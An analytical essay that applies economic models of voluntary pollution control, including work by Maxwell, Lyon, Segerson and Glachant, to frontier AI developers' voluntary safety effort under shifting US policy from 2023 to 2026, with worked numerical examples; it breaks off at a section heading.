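# Does the threat of regulation drive voluntary AI safety effort?

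## Voluntary AI safety effort and United States policy from 2023 to 2026

Voluntary AI safety effort is the spending, testing, disclosure, restraint or delay that an AI company undertakes for safety when no law in force requires it. Most of it takes place at frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten. Congress has passed no statute on how these firms must test or release their models, so apart from some state and European law, their safety efforts have mostly been voluntary.

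Economists have long explained voluntary restraint by firms as a way to head off a law that would cost them more. If AI developers volunteer safety effort for this reason, the effort should fall when a law becomes less likely and recover when it becomes likely again. Changes in federal policy have come fairly close to testing this. In 2023 and 2024 the government was moving towards rules for frontier AI. A new administration threw those rules out in January 2025, but in June 2026 it forced one developer to withdraw its two best models.

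A binding rule is a law, regulation or order whose breach carries a legal penalty. The regulatory threat combines the likelihood firms see of government imposing such a rule with how much the rule would cost them. Multiplying the two gives a first approximation, so a 10 per cent chance of a rule that would cost a developer $1 billion is as large a threat as a 50 per cent chance of one that would cost $200 million. Both likelihood and cost matter because legislators often make a bill more likely to pass by making it milder. Since a statute would bind all developers, they all gain when one developer's voluntary safety effort prevents it. Each is therefore tempted to leave the effort to the others, which economists call free-riding.

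### What developers volunteer, and what outsiders can see

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 included most of the usual voluntary safety measures. Like several of its rivals, OpenAI has a safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. (Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model that reaches a stated danger threshold before adequate safeguards exist.) Dangerous-capability tests compare each new model with the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. This put Sol below the framework's "Cyber Critical" threshold. OpenAI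 published these results with a system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, and brought in outside testers to attack the model's safeguards.

Anthropic described similar work on its Fable 5 model in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testing organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts at misuse, and conceded that this policy hurt it with customers. Developers can also hold a model back or release it to a few users first.

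Outsiders can see only part of a developer's voluntary safety effort. They can see the framework, the system card, the release date, and whatever an outside tester is free to publish. They cannot see tests that the developer ran but left out of its report, or a model that it quietly shelved. A delay is hard to spot unless the company had announced a date or an employee talks. Spending figures come only from the developers, who do not always publish them. OpenAI put more than 700,000 GPU-hours into automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards and wrote that it was devoting more computing power to safety than ever before, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison.

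The gap matters for any test of the theory. A firm that wants to impress legislators has the most reason to do work they can see, so if the threat of regulation weakens, the firm might first publish less detailed reports. But it could also keep publishing the same reports while doing less of the work behind them.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2025

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* on July 21, 2023. According to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the list began with running security tests before release, sharing information about how to manage risks, and investing in cybersecurity. A company that broke these commitments faced embarrassment but no legal penalty.

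Firmer policy followed within months, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order required AI companies to submit their safety tests to the government (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Meanwhile, California legislators took up SB 1047, the most prominent American bill aimed at frontier models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its final version would have required developers to file safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose failures led to such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

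President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the statutory notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the duty to submit safety test results, which Trump called overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. It also complicates counts of voluntary effort over time, because a company that gave officials its test results was obeying a rule before the revocation and volunteering afterward. A tally of voluntary acts could therefore have risen in early 2025 without any change in what developers did.

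The policy statements of 2025 put speed and competition first. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The law firm McDermott recounts both in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI rules that turned to federal preemption, the legal displacement of state laws by federal law. Another law firm, DWT (2025), also traced this order to the wish to win "the AI race". The revocation and these statements make up the federal retreat, which is the United States government's withdrawal in 2025 from the previous administration's AI safety rules and plans.

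### The turn of June 2026

The debut of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, forced the White House to reconsider whether government should evaluate such systems, according to CIO Dive. Officials drafted an order that would have given them up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, with technology executives in attendance. The White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, distinguishes two objections to the draft. The more prominent was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China, and the other was that a voluntary review might become a licensing requirement.

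Trump signed a shorter version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its preamble he still took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help officials choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for a mandatory licence. Developers can decline to take part without breaking the law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of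 gaps in coverage if major firms do so.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the department required Anthropic to obtain permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

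Commerce relied on export-control law in a new way, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued.

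Anthropic believed officials had acted because they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. By its account, the demonstration it reviewed turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It added that government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute. In a later statement reproduced by MLex (2026), Anthropic said the report on the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Critics doubted the government's motive as well as its method. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company, because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic.

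Commerce eased the controls on June 26 by letting selected partners use Mythos 5. It lifted them on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access began to return the next day, though at first only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

While those controls were still in force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time that American officials had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful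 new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). It also said that it did not want such vetting to become the "long-term default". OpenAI released the model generally on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), so the restriction lasted thirteen days.

Anthropic withdrew its models under a legal order, whereas no law obliged OpenAI to accept the request to delay its release. OpenAI's delay therefore counts as voluntary, although the company had an obvious reason to cooperate, having just seen a rival forced to withdraw its products. Anthropic's withdrawal may not explain the whole delay, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12. Others saw little difference between a request and an order here. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan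 Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". In August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for and kept it secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, describes that framework as voluntary in name only.

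### The president, Congress and the midterm elections

None of this made Trump friendlier to legislation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’* (2026) reports that he made that complaint in August. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* and other outlets reported that on September 14, after a run of public warnings from AI executives, he rejected new guardrails again and wrote that a smart president was all the control AI needed. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, and his comment about the developers is more relevant to the theory. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.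 Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it a stopgap for the legislation that Trump still opposed.

On November 3, 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. They gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They plan to pursue independent testing of advanced AI systems and clearer liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

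Observers disagree about how much this changed. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that sets tough standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. Hashim argues that the new majorities need few Republican votes in the Senate, that Republicans are freer to defy Trump after a heavy defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition. According to the Reuters report, any such law is unlikely while Trump is in office, though one analyst it quotes, Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Hashim's forecast depends on Trump signing the kind of bill he spent the autumn denouncing. Hearings are more likely, since they don't need his signature, and Democrats are already talking about calling AI executives to testify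 under oath.

### Three periods

These events divide the years since 2023 into three periods.

| Period | Dates | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| High threat | 2023 to 2024 | White House commitments; Executive Order 14110; SB 1047 until its veto |
| Low threat | 2025 to mid-2026 | Revocation of Biden's order; AI Action Plan; order against state AI laws |
| Partly returned threat | From mid-2026 | Commerce letter to Anthropic; request to limit GPT-5.6; Democratic victory in the midterms |

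The threat of regulation came back in a different form. In 2023 and 2024, developers could expect general rules to follow a long public debate. In June 2026, they faced sudden action against individual companies. A general statute became a serious prospect again only in November.

### How to measure a threat, and why the dating is open to dispute

Testing the theory requires knowing what developers believed about coming rules, which they do not publish. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, each with a different flaw.

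The number of AI bills in Congress is not very informative, because it mixes bills to regulate the industry with bills to help it grow. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) found dozens in both chambers by September 2026. A single bill can also add some rules and remove others. The most comprehensive of the bipartisan proposals, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would also set aside state laws on AI development for three years. A developer worried mainly about state laws might welcome it. Votes are better evidence because they have political consequences for legislators, but there were hardly any. That September, the second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he saw no AI measure close to a vote.

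Official statements are plentiful, but they can understate the threat of regulation. Taken at face value, section 3(c) of the June 2, 2026 order put the chance of a federal licence near zero, yet Anthropic needed one ten days later. Polls can overstate the threat, because they show how much support a law would have if leaders took it up but give little indication of whether they will. Most voters wanted new AI regulation in the October poll that Claims Journal cites, and Congress had still passed nothing. Share prices are a better measure in principle, because investors weigh the chance of a rule together with its cost. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, and Reuters attributed this partly to fear of the new Congress. But investors were also worried that spending on AI would not pay off, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two fears in one day's trading.

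The measures are so poor that the periods could reasonably be divided at other dates. Firms look ahead, so the threat of regulation probably began to fall before January 2025, perhaps with the California veto in September 2024 or Trump's election that November. If developers cut back in the last months of 2024, a comparison by calendar year would count that cut in the high-threat period and understate the threat's effect. Some threat also remained in the low-threat period, because state and European rules kept advancing.

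The return is even harder to date. If only general legislation counts, the third period starts on November 4, 2026, when Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, judged that a brief era of deregulation had given way to more oversight. That leaves about a month of evidence. Starting in June gives half a year, but it requires treating the Commerce letter as the kind of threat that the theory is about. One objection is that firms volunteer effort to prevent a rule only if they think the effort will work, and Anthropic received the letter even though it had already let government testers attack Fable's safeguards before launch. But Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards, which suggests that effort still helped. On balance, June is the better starting point, because from then on every developer knew that the government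 could and would stop a release.

Model capability also complicates the comparison, whichever dates are used. According to Axios' source, the official explanation for the GPT-5.6 request was that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and that the administration had not otherwise become stricter. More dangerous models give government a reason to step in and developers a reason to be careful even if government does nothing. A rise in safety effort after mid-2026 could therefore come from the threat of regulation or from the danger of the models themselves. The fall in the threat of regulation in January 2025 is cleaner evidence because it followed an election and a change of president, with no sudden change in what the models could do.

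## The economic model: why firms act before a law is passed

How far voluntary safety effort should have fallen in 2025 depends on what developers gained from it. Economists worked out one answer in the 1990s by studying why companies sometimes cut pollution before a law requires it. In one of their two main models, firms do just enough to keep the public from campaigning for a law. In the other, a firm bargains with a regulator who can ask the legislature for one. In both, effort generally falls as a law becomes less likely. With a small addition, the bargaining model also predicts how much effort should remain once the threat is gone.

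### Keeping the public out of politics

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a game between an industry and consumers who buy its product but also suffer from its pollution. (The *Journal of Law and Economics* published the paper in 2000.) The game has three stages:

1. Each firm chooses how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none.
2. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to enter politics. If they stay out, no law follows. If they enter, they lobby for stricter rules, the firms lobby against them, and the contest settles how much more the firms must cut.
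3. The firms compete in the market. Each chooses how much to produce, while bearing the cost of its voluntary cuts and of any that the law added.

Economists solve such a game backwards, because a firm in the first stage has to forecast the other two. In the market stage, pollution control raises both the cost of each item and the firm's fixed costs, and each further unit of control costs more than the last. Profits therefore fall at an increasing rate as control gets stricter. A firm can use this to estimate how much a law would hurt it, and so how hard to lobby in the stage before. Each side increases its lobbying until the last dollar spent brings just a dollar of benefit. Each extra dollar achieves less because officials have limited time for any one issue.

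Before consumers can lobby, they incur what Maxwell and colleagues call organising costs. They must find out what the pollution does to them and which remedies would work, and then agree on a common strategy. Firms have similar tasks, but they are far fewer in number than consumers, and each can easily estimate what a rule would cost it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore set firms' organising costs to zero in their model.

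Consumers will enter politics only if they expect to gain more from a law than they would spend on getting it. In the first stage, then, firms only need to do enough that the remaining improvement isn't worth that expense. Consumers accept less than the law would give them because getting it is expensive. The firms save the difference between what they do voluntarily and what the law would require, as well as the money they would have spent on lobbying.

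Voluntary pollution control deters consumers from entering politics in an unusual way. A company that wants to keep a rival out of its market normally tries to make entry less rewarding. Voluntary control makes entering politics more rewarding, because consumers would start their campaign with some pollution already controlled. But it raises the payoff from staying out by even more, so they stay out.

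### How organising costs set the level of effort

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, later simplified the game. The industry acts as one firm, and a single advocacy group represents the public. Voluntary control at level V costs the industry V², and each unit of control is worth 1 to the group. A law would require 0.5 units. Campaigning for the law costs the group k, and the law then passes with probability p. If it fails, the industry's voluntary control stays in place.

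By campaigning, the group has a chance p of gaining the difference between the law and what the industry already does, which is 0.5 − V. It stays out if this expected gain is no greater than its cost:

p(0.5 − V) ≤ k, or V ≥ 0.5 − k/p

The industry never does more than this minimum, because extra effort would bring it no benefit. It compares the cost of the minimum with the expected cost of doing nothing and facing a campaign, which is p times 0.5², or 0.225 when p is 0.9. The table shows this comparison for four levels of organising cost, two of which (0.17 and 0.05) come from Lyon and Maxwell's simulations.

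| Group's cost of campaigning | Effort needed to keep it out | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effort, since the group stays out anyway |
| 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.225 | Makes the effort |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.225 | Makes the effort |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.225 | No effort; it risks the law |

As campaigning gets cheaper, the industry has to do more voluntarily to keep the group out of politics, because a smaller remaining gain is enough to make the group campaign. Once the cost of campaigning falls below about 0.023, keeping the group out costs the industry more than risking a law, so it volunteers nothing.

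Maxwell and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger model. They concluded from it that a government that subsidises the public's participation in politics could make campaigning so easy that firms give up on voluntary effort, which would leave both firms and the public worse off. They also found that firms can prevent the law over a wider range of organising costs when they coordinate than when each acts alone and can free-ride. They therefore favour letting competitors agree on voluntary standards, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

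The chance of the law matters too. Suppose the cost of campaigning stays at 0.17. The industry makes 0.31 units of effort when p is 0.9 but only 0.16 when p is 0.5. Once p drops to 0.34, it makes none, because the group would no longer find a campaign worthwhile. So effort can disappear while a law would still have a one-in-three chance of passing if anyone pushed for it. (The decline is not this smooth at every level of organising cost.)

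### Who gains when firms head off a law

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that both sides do better when firms prevent a law by acting voluntarily than they would after a political fight. The firms' gain is expected, since they volunteer only when it raises their profits.

Each unit of voluntary pollution control reduces what a later law would add, but by less than a full unit. If consumers fought for a law after the firms had acted, they would therefore end up with more pollution control in total than if the firms had done nothing. If they still choose not to fight, they must prefer what they already have to that improved outcome. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation* magazine, 2003), Lyon argues more simply that citizens who find an industry's efforts inadequate can still press for a law, using the political resources they have saved.

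This result depends on counting each side's political spending as a real cost, so part of the gain from avoiding a fight is the money saved. It also requires that lobbying by one side has little effect on how much the other side's next dollar achieves. Otherwise, voluntary effort could weaken the public's position in a later fight, and the public might stay out only because it expected to lose.

In the model, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and voluntary effort can leave pollution control even weaker. So even if voluntary effort leaves the public better off than a lobbying battle would have, the public may still have much less protection than it should.

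Maxwell and colleagues also assume that firms cannot undo their voluntary effort. For example, a firm might build the effort into its production technology, or use advertising to tie its image irrevocably to that effort. A logging company might sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts timber. These commitments are much harder to reverse than a safety framework, which a developer can rewrite.

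In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) model a firm that can cut pollution voluntarily before the regulator tries to negotiate an agreement with it. If the talks fail, the regulator proposes a law to the legislature, and the more work it puts into making the case, the more likely the law is to pass. But if the firm has already cut some of its pollution, a law would achieve less, so the regulator has less reason to work for one. The firm then negotiates under a weaker threat and concedes less. Voluntary effort therefore lowers welfare in this setting, although it raises welfare when the regulator can only legislate.

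Fleckinger and Glachant's result also depends on the model's assumptions. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass, early voluntary effort leaves welfare unchanged. It therefore seems fair to treat Maxwell and colleagues' welfare result as a possibility and to put more trust in their prediction that firms respond to the threat of regulation.

### Bargaining with a regulator

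In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and a 1998 journal article, Segerson and Miceli focus on the negotiation between a regulator and a firm. The regulator proposes a level of pollution control. If the two fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with probability p. The firm accepts any level that costs it no more than the expected cost of refusing, which could lead to a costly law or no law at all. The regulator accepts any level that is at least as good for society, on average, as leaving the matter to the legislature.

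Segerson and Miceli show that a regulator and a single firm can always find a voluntary agreement that benefits both. One reason is that an agreement can give the firm more flexibility than a statute and cost less to administer. Fleckinger and Glachant add that both sides gain from certainty. Because each further unit of pollution control costs more than the last, the firm would pay less for a certain, moderate level of control than it would on average if it risked either a strict law or none.

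Both sides would usually accept a range of effort levels, and bargaining power determines where in that range they settle. A regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the highest level the firm will accept, while a firm that can make such an offer gives only the lowest level the regulator will accept. A higher probability of legislation, p, raises both limits because failing to agree becomes riskier for the firm and less risky for the regulator. Segerson and Miceli find that the agreed level generally rises with p. If p is large enough, the agreement may reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. When there are several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

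### A worked example

This example applies the bargaining model to an AI developer, using invented numbers. Suppose that safety effort s costs the developer s² and brings it a private benefit of 4s, perhaps because customers value a safer product. The net cost is s² − 4s. With no law in prospect, the developer would choose s = 2, where the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, for a net gain of 4. A law would require s = 10, at a net cost of 100 − 40 = 60.

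A developer that refuses to make an agreement pays 60 with probability p. Otherwise it goes back to s = 2 and gains 4. It will therefore accept an agreed level s as long as

s² − 4s ≤ 60p − 4(1 − p)

The right-hand side simplifies to 64p − 4. Adding 4 to both sides turns the left-hand side into a square:

(s − 2)² ≤ 64p, so s ≤ 2 + 8√p

This is the most the developer will accept. The least the regulator will accept depends on what it wants. Suppose for simplicity that it cares only about the average level of effort and can go to the legislature for free. If it refuses an agreement, it gets effort of 10 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 8p.

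| Chance of the law (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.16 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

The chance of the law falls by three quarters between the first row and the second. If the regulator holds all the bargaining power, effort drops from 8.4 to 5.2, which halves the amount above 2. If the developer holds all the power, effort drops from 7.1 to 3.3, which cuts the amount above 2 by three quarters. How much the same change in policy affects safety therefore depends on who has more bargaining power.

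The firm would make the last 2 units of effort even without a threat, because they are profitable. Fleckinger and Glachant make the same distinction by counting only effort beyond what is already profitable for the firm. The theory allows for some effort at p = 0, so it is consistent with a developer continuing to test its models after Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. Testing the theory requires measuring whether effort fell, and by how much.

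In the formula, the first few percentage points of probability have the largest effect. Raising p from zero to 0.04 lifts the most the developer will accept from 2 to 3.6, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.64 adds only 0.2. If state and European rules kept the threat slightly above zero in 2025, developers might have kept up noticeably more effort than they would have with no threat. The exact pattern depends on the assumption that costs rise with the square of effort, so real firms could respond more evenly.

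A milder law also weakens the threat. If the law required only s = 6, its net cost to the developer would be 12, and at p = 0.64 the developer would accept a level of at most 5.2, the same as under the stricter law at p = 0.16. So if legislators soften a bill from 10 to 6, it has to become four times as likely to pass to draw the same effort from the developer.

### The same parts in frontier AI

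In the pollution models, the people who buy the product also suffer from the pollution. With AI, users of a model bear some of its risks, but the mass casualties that California's SB 1047 was meant to prevent could just as easily fall on people who had never used one. The role of consumers in the pollution models therefore falls to voters, along with the advocacy groups and legislators who take up their cause. Maxwell and colleagues show that heading off a law benefits the firms and consumers in their model, but that result doesn't cover people in other countries who have no say in American law.

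Organising costs are what these people must spend to push for a law. They have to learn what frontier models can do, decide which remedy would help and hold a coalition together while a bill moves through the legislature. These costs are probably high, because the subject is technical and the companies hold much of the evidence. A model with alarming abilities, such as Mythos, lowers the costs by making the danger easier to explain. An old bill also lowers them if legislators can reuse its text.

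A developer's own disclosures have the same effect. A detailed system card may reassure the public, but it also gives campaigners material they would otherwise have to gather themselves. In the model, when campaigning is easier, firms must do more to keep the public out of politics. A developer that anticipates this might prefer safety efforts that look good to the public but disclose little.

The assumption that firms organise for free looks reasonable for this industry. There are few frontier developers, and the phone calls that reportedly stopped the executive order of May 2026 suggest that technology leaders can reach senior officials quickly.

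The cost of a law to a developer depends on how much it requires beyond what the developer already does. A law requiring safety frameworks and system cards would cost little for a developer that already publishes them, so it would give that developer little reason to volunteer anything more. Requiring approval before release would be a much bigger burden, because a delay could cost a developer sales and let its rivals catch up. The limits on GPT-5.6 and the nearly three weeks that Anthropic's customers spent without Fable 5 give some idea of the scale. Liability of the kind in SB 1047 is harder to price, because the disasters it covers may never happen but could cost a developer enormous sums.

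Some firms may even expect to gain from a law. A federal law that overrode stricter state laws could save developers money. Lyon's article in *Regulation* explains that a firm can also profit from a rule that hurts its competitors more, and gives the example of DuPont. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After new evidence of the damage appeared in 1988, it volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Its decision encouraged governments to agree in 1990 to phase them out completely, and DuPont gained more from the phase-out than any other producer. Models in which firms act to head off a law don't describe a firm like DuPont, and they may not fully describe Anthropic, which has asked for a law that would let government block unsafe AI models.

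The White House has usually been the regulator in the bargaining model. It secured the voluntary commitments of July 2023 while moving towards binding rules, which is close to what Segerson and Miceli describe. But their model works only if the regulator wants more effort than the firm would choose for itself. The White House did not want this during the federal retreat, so only the states and Europe applied this kind of pressure.

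The bargaining resumed in June 2026, with a much clearer penalty for refusing. The Commerce letter to Anthropic had already sharply raised p, as defined in the worked example, when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

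## When the models predict little or no fall in effort

In their simplest form, the two models treat the industry as one firm, assume that it keeps its promises and take the chance of a law as given. These assumptions fit frontier AI poorly, because several developers compete, each can rewrite its safety framework when it likes, and their actions affect how hard officials push for a law. In models that allow for these facts, effort can stay the same for a while after a law becomes less likely, or it can already be so low that it has little room to fall.

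### Free-riding

Maxwell and colleagues show that firms that cannot coordinate will not sustain the level of effort the industry would choose if it could act together. Any one firm would gain by stopping, even though the public would then campaign for a law, because its rivals' work has already reduced what the law would add. The firms can sustain a lower level of effort, because each knows that the campaign will start without its share, and that share is small enough to be worth doing. They may therefore still prevent a law if the public would accept a little effort, but not if it would take a lot to satisfy the public.

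In that model every firm does somewhat less than it should. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, explain why some firms might make all the cuts while others make none. Their example has two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100 if left alone. The government wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss that target. Cutting emissions by x units costs a firm x² dollars. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

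| | Firm 2 volunteers | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 volunteers | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 does not | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both volunteer, either can raise its profit from $96 to $100 by quitting and leaving the other to cut all 4 units. The remaining volunteer carries on, since $84 is better than the $64 it would earn under the tax. In a larger industry, the volunteers form the smallest group that can profitably meet the target. Each member stays because the agreement would collapse without it. Dawson and Segerson (2000) found in an earlier version that free-riding does not necessarily get worse as an industry grows. But if no firm can profitably meet the target alone, nobody volunteering is also a stable outcome.

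Dawson and Segerson treat the tax as certain. If the tax followed a missed target only with probability p, two firms that did nothing could each expect to earn 100 − 36p dollars. A lone volunteer earning $84 would continue until p fell below 0.44, and then stop. Two firms that could bind each other to share the work would continue until p fell below 0.11. So the threat might fall a long way without any effect before a small further fall ended the effort.

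Wide differences between AI developers therefore do not count against the theory. A developer that left the work to others in 2024 had little to cut in 2025, so an industry average could hide a steep fall at the one or two firms that had been doing the work. The example doesn't show which firms those would be.

It also overstates a lone volunteer's chance of preventing a law. One firm's extra pollution cuts make up for another firm's failure to cut, but a careful AI developer cannot undo a disaster caused by a careless one. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A developer has less reason to volunteer if it expects a rival's accident to lead to a law anyway.

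### When a law looks unavoidable

Voluntary effort can head off a law only if what firms do still affects whether it passes. A law that will probably pass if firms do nothing gives them a strong reason to act, unless it will probably pass whatever they do, in which case it gives them none. Something similar happened in the simplified game, where the industry's effort dropped to zero once campaigning became cheap enough.

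Maxwell and colleagues find that this drop doesn't have to happen. Even if the public can organise for free, it still has to pay for lobbying, and that expense may be enough to let firms keep it out of politics. Lobbying tends to be expensive when the public still has much to gain from stricter rules and when firms' costs rise steeply, which makes them fight hard. A proposal to license frontier models could easily produce such a fight.

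Developers probably did not see a general law as unavoidable in 2024, since Newsom's veto showed that a bill could be stopped even after passing the legislature. They are more likely to see one as unavoidable after the 2026 midterms. If they come to share Hashim's expectation of a tough federal law within months, they will have less reason to volunteer anything in the hope of preventing it. They may still start early on the work the law would require, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from effort meant to prevent the law.

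This complication can make the theory too easy to defend, because its supporters can attribute a rise in effort to the threat and a fall to the threat having become too strong. Before measuring effort, a researcher therefore has to say whether developers still thought they could stop the law.

### Promises that firms can break

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, starts from the fact that almost no voluntary agreement is legally binding. In this model, a regulator and a polluter agree on a level of pollution control. If the polluter breaks the agreement, the regulator can only ask Congress for a law, which arrives later and which the polluter can lobby to weaken. The polluter keeps its promise only if

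cost of the promise ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying)

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the firm puts on future costs. If δ is zero, the firm cares only about the present and won't keep any promise that costs it anything.

Such a firm would still sign. If it refuses, the regulator goes to Congress at once, but if it signs and then cheats, it at least postpones the law. Glachant finds that, for this reason, the polluter is willing to sign any agreement, however strict. The regulator therefore can't infer from the signature whether the firm will comply. A regulator unsure of δ may have to ask for less than it wants to get a promise the firm will keep. This problem is worse when the legislature gives in easily to lobbyists, because the threat of a weak law does less to deter cheating.

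The same condition shows which promises a developer would still keep if the threat fell. Suppose a law and the lobbying over it would cost the developer 60, and δ is 0.9. If breaking a promise were certain to bring the law, the developer would keep any promise that cost it up to 54. If the chance of the law were only 20 per cent, the limit would be about 11. If publishing a report cost 5 and delaying a product cost 30, the developer would then keep a promise to publish the report but break a promise to delay the product.

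The White House commitments of 2023 are promises of this kind, and so are most safety frameworks. A pause commitment is unusual because it costs a developer almost nothing until a model approaches the danger threshold, when it may cost months of sales. A developer could keep such a commitment throughout 2025, even though the threat of regulation had gone, and drop it only when it would have to pause. The timing would then depend as much on the model's capabilities as on politics.

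Competition also weakens promises. A developer that expects next year's models to decide who leads the market has little reason to worry about a law that might arrive in three years. Glachant's *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007), the published version of the work, advises governments to use such agreements selectively, depending on the industry and on how much lobbying influences the legislature.

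### Effort that weakens the threat

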